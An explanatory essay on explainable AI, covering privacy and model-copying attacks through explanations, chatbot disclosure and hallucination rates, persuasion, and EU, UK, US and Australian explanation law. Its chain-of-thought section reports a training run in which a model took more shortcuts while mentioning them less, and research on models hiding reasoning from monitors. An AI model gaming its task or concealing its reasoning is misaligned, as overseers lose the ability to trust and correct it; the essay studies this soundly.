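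Several people may see the explanation of a decision about one person. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an online loan system in which a developer consults an explanation to investigate a reported error. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, researchers reconstructed people's data from explanations provided by commercial services. In another, explanations revealed sensitive characteristics such as race or sex even when the developers had removed them from the model's data.

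### Copying the model

Explanations can also help someone copy the model, which mainly threatens the company's secrets. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that state how much the output changes with each input. For the lender's formula, these figures are its weights: 0.5, 2 and −0.4. An applicant who knows her own data and her score of 51 can subtract the weighted inputs from her score to get the starting value of 30, so she needs only one explanation to recover the whole model.

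Complicated models are harder to copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli's group needed ten such explanations to copy a network that reads handwritten digits with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. Another team needed 2.5 million queries to copy a larger image classifier with 81 percent accuracy. A bank would presumably notice an applicant who asked for that many explanations, but an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

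Milli and colleagues write that companies keep models secret because competitors could use them, applicants could game them, and the models might leak their training data. Only the last reason concerns privacy, so when a company cites privacy in refusing to explain a decision, it is fair to ask whether it is protecting the people in that data or its own interests.

### How large is the risk?

The risk varies so much that Oksuz and colleagues do not rank explanation methods by it. In one study, an attack using counterfactual explanations from a model trained on home-equity credit data identified 5.13 percent of the people in the training data, while wrongly identifying 1 percent of people outside it. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the same attack performed about as well as guessing.

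The danger also depends on what share of the attacker's candidates were in the data. If 1,000 were in the data and 1,000 were not, he would correctly name 51 and wrongly name 10, so about five in six of his guesses would be right. If still 1,000 were in the data but 99,000 were not, he would wrongly name 990, and about 95 percent of his guesses would be wrong.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found much larger leaks. While wrongly naming only one in 1,000 other images, its attack identified 5 to 29 percent of the training images with Shapley values and 43 to 81 percent with Anchors. These are probably worst cases, since the researchers tried the attack with 20 random starting points and kept the best. The attack may also have partly learned to tell image sources apart, because they prepared it using training images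 from one source and other images from a different source. When both came from the same source, in a test of seven methods, it identified about half a percent at most. Oksuz and colleagues note that mature studies of language models are scarce, so none of these figures is strong evidence about chatbots.

### What protection costs

Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced the leaks by adjusting the settings of the explanation methods or by altering the explanations. They capped extreme values, deleted weak ones and added noise. This cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, and they reported an average loss of usefulness of no more than 3.3 percent.

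They measured usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They had considered measuring faithfulness but dropped it because it gave inconsistent results across methods. An explanation that gave every applicant the same three shares would be perfectly stable but useless, so the loss in explanation quality could be much larger than their results suggest.

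In the loan example, suppose the lender raises or lowers each share by up to 2 points, and the applicant sees −3 for income, −2 for years in the job and −5 for debts. The snooper would now put her income at 54,000, which is still close. But the applicant would wrongly conclude that her debts had counted against her the most.

Developers can instead protect the training records with differential privacy by adding noise while they train the model. Explanations calculated only from the finished model then have the same protection. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests, the noise reduced the models' usefulness by 2.5 to 10 percent. Training this way would not help the applicant whose explanation has reached someone who should not see it, because her record was never in the training data. It also would not stop anyone from copying the model.

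Ordinary security protects her without making her explanation worse. Examples include encrypting the explanation, limiting which employees can open it and deleting it when nobody needs it any more.

### Who has to be open to whom?

An institution can be open about how it makes decisions without exposing the people whose data it uses. Washington's school district could publish its formula, its error rates and the name of the official in charge without revealing any pupil's test results. Transparency and privacy are harder to reconcile when explaining a decision about one person depends on other people's data, as it did for the teacher Sarah Wysocki, whose evaluation drew on her pupils' test results.

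Demands for openness can also put an institution's staff under observation. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can be a form of surveillance when it requires experts to justify themselves to the public. Experts who have to give reasons that everyone can understand may invent some, or make only decisions that are easy to defend. A social worker might sense from long experience that a child is in danger, but wait to act until she has a reason she can write on a form. Nguyen accepts that this surveillance also restrains bias and corruption, so he sees a trade-off and does not argue for secrecy.

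His argument is a weak objection to publishing a lending formula, because a formula has no expert judgement to spoil. It matters more for the officials who review a model's decisions, since their job may be to notice what the formula leaves out.

Disclosure to a regulator or an auditor eases these conflicts. An auditor can examine the training data and run thousands of tests under a duty of confidentiality, and may have the expertise to understand reasons that the public would not. In a 2025 case about trade secrets and access rights, the EU's highest court similarly let an authority or court see the disputed information first. Kim and Routledge compare such a body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval gives patients some assurance about drugs they cannot test themselves. Gillis and Simons also want institutions to justify themselves to regulators, who have the powers and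 resources to act that isolated individuals lack. But they cite a warning that such regulators can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses".

The refused applicant has no easy way to tell whether an auditor is competent or too close to the industry. If only the auditor receives an explanation, the applicant also loses the chance to answer it, for example by saying that she spent her year out of work nursing her mother. A lender could avoid much of this loss by giving her its data on her and its main reasons for refusing her, and showing the full model and other people's records only to the auditor. She would still have to take the auditor's word that the model treats people like her fairly.

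## What does a chatbot's user need to know, and can explanations mislead?

Suppose the refused applicant gives up on the lender and asks a chatbot what to do about her debts of 15,000. No institution is deciding anything about her now, and she can ignore the reply or ask a different chatbot. Arguments like Vredenburgh's, which concern institutions people cannot avoid, therefore give her little claim to an explanation. But bad advice can still make it harder for her to run her own life.

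If a chatbot tells a user to replace her debts with a single loan from a particular company, she might want to know that her adviser is an AI system, who shaped or paid for the advice, how far to trust it, and why the chatbot recommended this loan. Only the last is a demand for explainability, while the rest are demands for transparency.

### Knowing that it is a machine

A user who opens a chatbot app already knows she is talking to a machine, but someone typing to "Anna" on a debt advice website may not. She may assume that Anna has helped other people through the same trouble and would be ashamed, or lose her job, if the advice were bad. She may hide an embarrassing debt from Anna, or take the loan partly because Anna has been so patient. These are reasonable ways to treat a person, but Anna is a chatbot, and a company that lets the user believe otherwise is using a false belief to influence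 her decisions.

Disclosure can matter even if it would not change what a chatbot's user does. Rubel and colleagues compared keeping people in ignorance with telling them a kind lie. The comparison fits here because, without disclosure, the user would wrongly think that somebody had taken an interest in her troubles.

One objection to disclosure is that some people will probably reject good advice just because a machine wrote it. But a company that hides the machine's role for their own good is deciding for them whom to trust, when it could answer their doubts with evidence that the advice is sound. Disclosure also requires no understanding of the model's workings, reveals no one else's data and does not make the advice less accurate. It is therefore the easiest of the four demands to defend, and some laws now require it.

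Mixed cases are harder. A human adviser might use AI to correct her spelling, or she might paste in an AI-written reply she has not read. The argument from autonomy suggests asking whether a sensible client would act differently if he knew how the AI had been used. Hardly anyone would care about the spelling, but most people would want to know that their adviser had not read the advice.

### Knowing who is behind the answer

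A chatbot's answer can reflect the choices of several organizations. The developer trained the model to favour some kinds of answer. The company that runs the website may have added instructions that the user never sees. An advertiser may have paid for a mention.

The applicant needs to know whether a recommendation is paid for because payment affects how much weight the recommendation deserves. A friend's recommendation of a lender is a sign that the lender treated the friend well, but a much weaker one if the friend earns a commission. Hiding the commission leads her to give the advice more weight than she would if she knew about it, which bypasses her judgement even when the loan is a good one.

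She is unlikely to discover such an influence by herself. Few people noticed the opinionated writing assistant's bias when it matched their own view. But telling her everything that shaped the answer would not help, because training involves far too many choices for anyone to list or read. It seems more reasonable to ask for disclosure of the influences that a careful person would take into account, such as payments and instructions to promote a product, and to ask the developer to publish a general account of how it wants the model to behave.

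Even if she knows that the lender paid, she may not know whether the chatbot would have recommended it without the payment.

### Knowing how far to trust it

The applicant does not have time to check every sentence of the reply. If she knew where the chatbot was likely to be wrong, she could check those parts and rely on the rest. Without that knowledge, she has to either let its judgement replace hers or do without its help.

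Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know something. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These numbers are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which the firm has since revised. Its 6,000 questions, on subjects such as law, health and software, are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The models cannot search the web or use other tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One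 question asks for the energy content of a type of coal fuel to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model would need to check a reliable source counts as not attempted.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

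The rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions for three models whose October scores allow the calculation. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its rate and its overall score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

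| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

Someone who takes answers on trust would be safer with Argon on questions like these, but someone who checks them might prefer Opus, which gets 17 more of them right. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, since a model that declined to answer anything would have a rate of zero. In a ranking from September, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

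The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate rose to 59 percent with the next Astra model. A user's idea of how far to trust a chatbot may therefore be out of date after one update.

None of this gives the odds that the advice about her debts is wrong, because her question is probably easier than those in the test and the chatbot may be able to look things up. An average rate also doesn't show which of the chatbot's answers are guesses. The 2019 study suggested that people may also adjust too little to such averages. A chatbot that says it doesn't know the lender's current fees would help her more than a percentage on a help page, because it would alert her to the missing information when she needed it.

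### Knowing why it answered as it did

If a user asks a chatbot why she should take the loan it recommended, she could want a normative explanation, which gives reasons in favour of the loan, or a causal explanation, which describes what led the chatbot to recommend it.

Often a chatbot's user needs only the reasons in favour of what it recommends. If it recommends a new loan and lists her current interest rate as 20 percent and the new rate as 9 percent, she can check both figures. They count in favour of the loan whether or not they influenced the recommendation. Someone turned down by a lender is worse off in this respect, because she needs to know what actually counted against her.

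What caused the chatbot's recommendation matters when the user cannot check the stated reasons herself. Suppose the chatbot adds that this lender is more considerate than others towards borrowers who fall behind. She can't easily verify this, so she has to trust that the chatbot recommended the lender for that reason, and not because of a payment or because her question mentioned the lender by name.

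A language model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it produced that answer. A model produces text piece by piece, and when someone asks it to explain an earlier answer, it produces more text in the same way, without looking up a record of the calculation behind the answer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models wrote step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresented the real reasons for their answers.

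Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more informative than an explanation written afterward, because the answer can depend on what the model has already written. But the model may also do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and training can make the chain of thought a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

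Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The developers wanted to penalize shortcuts, or ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent. Yet signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number of unmentioned ones would have grown from about 11 to about 46.

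In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The run involved shortcuts in training, not advice to customers, but a company could make a similar mistake with a chatbot. If the company penalized its chatbot for mentioning commissions, the chatbot might learn to leave them out of its reasons but keep recommending the same lenders.

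The problem may get worse as models improve. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that make written reasoning a poorer guide: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) worries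 about the link with text prediction and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

Developers can also overlook these abilities. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any later model he knew of, and that nobody had noticed because the test for it didn't exist when the model came out.

### Too much to take in

The applicant could get too little information or false information, but she could also get too much. If the chatbot answered her with six pages on interest rates, credit scores and insolvency law, she might give up and do whatever the last paragraph recommended.

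Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical model of this. They treat a person's sense of control as a battery that explanations drain. On a scale of explanation from 0 to 5, the rate at which the battery charges or drains is

rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × level − 0.01 × level²

The person's sense of control grows at level 1, where the rate is 0.04, but starts to shrink above a level of about 1.5. At level 4 the rate is −0.26, and the model predicts that an average person would stop using the system after about 25 minutes, while someone with a better working memory would last longer. It also predicts that decisions are best at level 2.

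These predictions come from simulations, and Margondai and Mouloua were still testing them on people. The simulations confirm only that the equations behave as expected. The claim that a moderate amount of explanation is best is partly built in, since the formula for decision quality is designed to rise and then fall as explanation increases. With the paper's values, that formula on its own peaks at a level of about 3.5, not 2, so there is little reason to trust the exact optimum. Even in the simulations, constant maximum explanation led to better decisions than no explanation, with average scores of 6.4 and 4.1. A policy that adjusted the amount to the person's state scored 7.8.

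"Autonomy" in this model also means a feeling of being in control, which is different from personal autonomy. A person can feel entirely in control while a hidden advertisement influences her choice. A chatbot that withheld an important warning to keep her comfortable would preserve that feeling but leave her less able to decide. It would also have to monitor her for signs of strain to adjust its explanations to her state, which Margondai and Mouloua admit could lead to surveillance or manipulation. They also ask whether it would be fair to give people with less mental capacity less information.

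### Reassurance and persuasion

A short explanation can also mislead. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to go along with a computer's request when it came with a "placebic" justification, which has the form of a reason but no content, such as "We recommend this loan because our analysis found it suitable for you." Language models can write much more convincing justifications, with fluent and specific reasons for a wrong answer. In the 2025 experiment on reliance, explanations also made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

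An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the applicant could pay off her 15,000 debt over three years at 20 percent interest, at about 557 a month. The chatbot recommends a ten-year loan at 9 percent and explains that this will more than halve her interest rate and reduce her payments to about 190 a month. Both statements are correct, but they leave her more confident and worse informed about what matters most, the total interest. She would pay about 7,800 in interest over the ten years, compared with about 5,100 over the three.

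Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust explanations. They argue that an important purpose of requiring reasons in law is to affect the person who decides. A judge who has to justify a ruling will consider it more carefully and worry about what colleagues will think. A program isn't affected in this way, so the explanation doesn't improve the decision, but it can still make people accept it. They conclude that a right to explanations of AI systems could sometimes do people more harm than good. Their argument applies better to software that explains a finished result than to a model that reasons in writing first, because that reasoning can change the answer. They also give too little weight to the effect on the people who build these systems, who may be more careful if they expect to have to defend the results.

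Their claims about what researchers have been trying to achieve are better supported. A 2017 survey of hundreds of papers found growing interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade people to try or buy something, while interest in showing how a system works had levelled off or declined. A later experiment with simulated driverless cars used explanations meant to make passengers comfortable with the car's manoeuvres so that they would not take over unnecessarily. That aim is reasonable if the car is driving well, but if it is not, the same explanation discourages the only person who could intervene from doing so.

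Persuasion can be compatible with autonomy. A good doctor persuades a patient by pointing out facts that bear on her choice, and may explain them differently to a nurse than to a bus driver. Persuasion threatens autonomy when an adviser chooses reasons for their effect on the listener rather than their relevance to her choice. If the chatbot has learned that the applicant is ashamed of her debts, it could begin by telling her, truthfully, that the new loan would stop the letters from several creditors. She might not mind hearing this, but she would probably object if she knew the chatbot had put it first because of her shame.

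### Explanations as advertising space

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* describes how lenders, employers and schools could sell advertising space beside the explanations they give for their decisions. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. At that moment, she is an ideal customer for a Python course, and companies could bid in an automatic auction to show her an ad for one. The paper argues that the income might persuade more organizations to explain their decisions to consumers, which few do at present.

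The paper also acknowledges that this could defeat the purpose of explaining. One danger is the "spam explanation", in which the provider includes unnecessary factors because advertisers will pay more for them. Another is that the lender can choose which of several true explanations to give. Many companies would like to sell the loan applicant a loan to reorganize her debts, but no one can sell her more years in her job. A lender that earned money from advertisements would therefore have a reason to mention the debts, and might even profit from refusing people.

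A chatbot can make an advertisement one of the reasons in its explanation instead of showing it alongside. The applicant could recognize a banner for a lender as an advertisement, but a sentence about how considerate the lender is looks like the rest of the advice.

### Would better explanations solve this?

Better explanations would largely solve the problem of overload. A chatbot can give its main reason in two sentences and let the user ask for more, so she decides how much to read and nobody has to monitor her state of mind. Better explanations also help when the user can check them. If the chatbot had set out the total cost of both options, the applicant would have seen that the loan with the lower rate cost more overall. Links to sources and plain admissions of ignorance help for the same reason.

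Training may also make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for instance because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. But this training does not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning that ended with "so I will recommend this lender" would predict the recommendation perfectly and could still omit the commission.

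The reply is weakest where the company providing the explanation gains from misleading the user. Such a company may know how to explain the loan and prefer not to, and a more skilful explanation would only make the user easier to persuade. She then needs a check that does not depend on the chatbot's account. A consumer group could ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and compare how often it recommends lenders that pay the company with how often it recommends equally cheap lenders that don't.

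## How much explanation do laws now require?

A consumer group can test a chatbot without the company's help, but someone who is refused a loan usually depends on the lender to explain why. Whether the lender must explain, and in how much detail, depends on where the applicant lives and sometimes on whether a person took part in the decision. Legislators have had to write rules without resolving the philosophical dispute, and their laws differ on who should get an explanation, what it should contain and when it is due.

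### A right nobody could find in the text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

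Article 15 lets people ask what data an organization holds about them. If the organization has made a decision of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organization to provide the same information without being asked.

The right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR, which is in the preamble and is not binding by itself. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. On their reading, a company only had to describe in general how its system worked, and could do so before making a decision about anyone. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if it helps people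 use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

Courts disagreed too. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights a system gives to factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead a person who asks why she was refused. Income may count for half of a model's decisions overall, for example, even if her refusal was mainly due to her credit history.

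Lenders that bought scores from a credit bureau could also avoid explaining them by saying that they had not calculated the scores, while the bureau could say that it had not decided anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

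But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant's right to know the system's logic is much less certain. An institution can therefore reduce the explanation it owes people by adding a human reviewer, even though experiments give little reason to expect that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro contract

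In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more than it already had.

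The agency had told CK only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 the Austrian court found this insufficient. The agency gave her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

By now there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit, whereas the real assessment had made her too great a risk for 10 euros a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive four things:

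- the personal data the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

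The Court held that Article 15 does contain "a genuine right to an explanation", which largely ended the old dispute. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot properly give their point of view or contest it, so the rights in Article 22 would be of little use without an explanation. The organization must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to tell which of their data the organization used.

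The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Washington teachers' technical reports had a similar problem. But the ruling is no reason for lenders to hide simple formulas, since a formula with three weights, like the one in the loan example, may be the shortest clear explanation.

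The words "actually applied" are just as important, because they rule out an explanation that is easy to follow but false. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to her being refused.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). A lender might then comply by telling the refused applicant that she would have passed with an income of 68,000. That would be a rather low standard for a right whose main purpose is to let people contest decisions. Kenji, the rejected job applicant, could be told truthfully that more experience would have changed the result, and never learn that his race had counted against him.

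Another provision of Article 15 partly makes up for this by letting people see their data and check it for errors. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend certain kinds of evidence for overturning a decision, and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to that evidence.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had excluded access to personal data, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because someone has to weigh the competing interests in each case. An organization that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see.

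The European approach is stricter than that of the Wisconsin courts in the case of Loomis, the defendant who objected to the COMPAS program. Those courts accepted the program's secrecy because, as Górski puts it, the sentence had a separate rationale. The European approach prevents a company from deciding for itself what it may keep secret. It would also let a court compare CK's score with other people's without showing her their data, though she would have to trust the court's comparison. The procedure can also be slow. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

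### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. Complaints by 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

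The Board says that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped the violations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives the dates as 2020 to 2022 and reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that automated systems alone no longer deactivate accounts permanently. It has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

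The authority found that Uber had failed on human oversight, by letting automated systems make decisions without human review, and on transparency, by not telling drivers enough about it. The fine therefore shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive, but companies can learn little from it about how good an explanation has to be. It is probably also easier for a regulator to prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that an explanation was too vague to be useful.

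### The AI Act

How much explanation the EU's AI Act requires depends on how risky the system is. Its list of stand-alone high-risk uses, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that select job applicants, evaluate workers, grade students, assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or price life and health insurance. It also includes several uses in policing, migration and the courts. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The table's dates for Articles 13, 14 and 50 come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

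| Article | Who benefits | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Decision-makers using a high-risk system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the outputs | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk system | A design that lets them understand its limits, overrule it and stop it | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
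| 50 | Chatbot users and people who encounter generated content | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
| 86 | Decision subjects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 December 2027 |

High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

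It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes made by the amending law, none of them to Article 86. The article is also in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so a rejected job applicant could argue that her right already exists. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as applying to the stand-alone systems themselves from December 2027, so an employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk in law until then. Someone who needs an explanation sooner would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

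Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so once it applies, it will help people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. If a recruiter rejects a candidate on the basis of a program's ranking, the candidate can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" even if the recruiter also considered the application. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the candidate must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not apply where another EU law already provides one.

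BEUC, the European consumers' organization, calls this right essential for accountability and redress in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Explaining is difficult for the employer, who usually bought the program from someone else. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that those with the legal duty to explain frequently lack the evidence to do so. Article 13 should help, since it requires the developer to give the employer the means to interpret the outputs.

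The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls". This seems to cover the program that listens for signs of cardiac arrest, which Robbins thought needed only to be accurate. If so, its developer will have to make its outputs interpretable to the operators who rely on it.

Chatbot users are entitled to much less explanation. The company behind "Anna", the debt adviser, must now tell users that Anna is a machine unless this is obvious. Article 50 does not require the company to say why Anna recommended a particular lender or whether the lender paid for it, though other consumer laws may.

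### Credit in the EU since November 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves the automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles her to human intervention. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and how it affected the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review.

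Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved", so the lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve the refusal. He thinks that Article 86 of the AI Act will not apply to credit scoring because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. The directive does not cover mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage still depends on the GDPR and perhaps, later, on Article 86.

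The rules may change again. The European Commission proposed GDPR amendments in the same package as the AI amendments, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI amendments had passed.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organizations have been able to make significant decisions by purely automated means on most legal grounds, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. She can still ask about the logic involved. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

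US credit law is older and applies whether a model or a bank manager made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons. Under the implementing regulation, it is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must disclose the factors that actually counted most, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan. However, the lender does not need to say how or why a factor counted against her. The applicant with a score of 51 might therefore receive a notice that mentions her income, debts and length of employment, without learning how much any of them would have had to change.

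Federal law has no such general rule for most other decisions, and some states have started to write their own. From 1 January 2027, California's rules will apply to businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. The businesses must notify people beforehand, in many cases let them opt out, and on request explain the system's logic and how they used its output. Colorado's postponed rules are due to take effect the same day. They focus on people who receive an unfavourable decision. These people should learn what part the system played and have a chance to correct their data and seek a human review.

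Australia requires less explanation. From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The public can then learn that a system exists, but the requirement doesn't give someone who receives a mistaken debt notice a right to an explanation of how the system produced it.

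### Are these rights any use?

Górski thinks a right to technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", meaning companies comply on paper while the people concerned learn nothing they can use. He cites research in which lawyers saw text with the words that had most influenced a program highlighted. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. A borrower who has been refused a loan is unlikely to understand such explanations better than lawyers do.

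Górski argues that lenders should provide a justification instead, as a judge must when she sets out the facts and the law and shows how her conclusion follows. A Polish court that consults an expert cannot justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter, and he thinks that a bank should not be able to justify its decision merely by citing a credit score either. The bank should state the relevant facts about the applicant, the legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them. In support, he cites guidelines endorsed by European data protection authorities, under which organizations should say why they consider the categories of data pertinent.

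For the applicant, this would mean hearing why it is reasonable to give points for years in a job. Attribution methods and counterfactuals leave out this normative explanation, so Górski has identified a real gap. But his comparison with judges also shows the danger of his proposal. A judge's stated reasons may differ from her actual ones, and so may a lender's. Kenji's employer could give a lawful justification based on his lack of experience even if the model had penalized him for his race. The applicant needs a justification of the rule that the lender "actually applied", in the Court's words.

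Current law also probably requires less than Górski says. He reads the credit directive broadly because it mentions the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. But a lender could explain how an applicant's four years in her job affected the decision without defending the rule it used.

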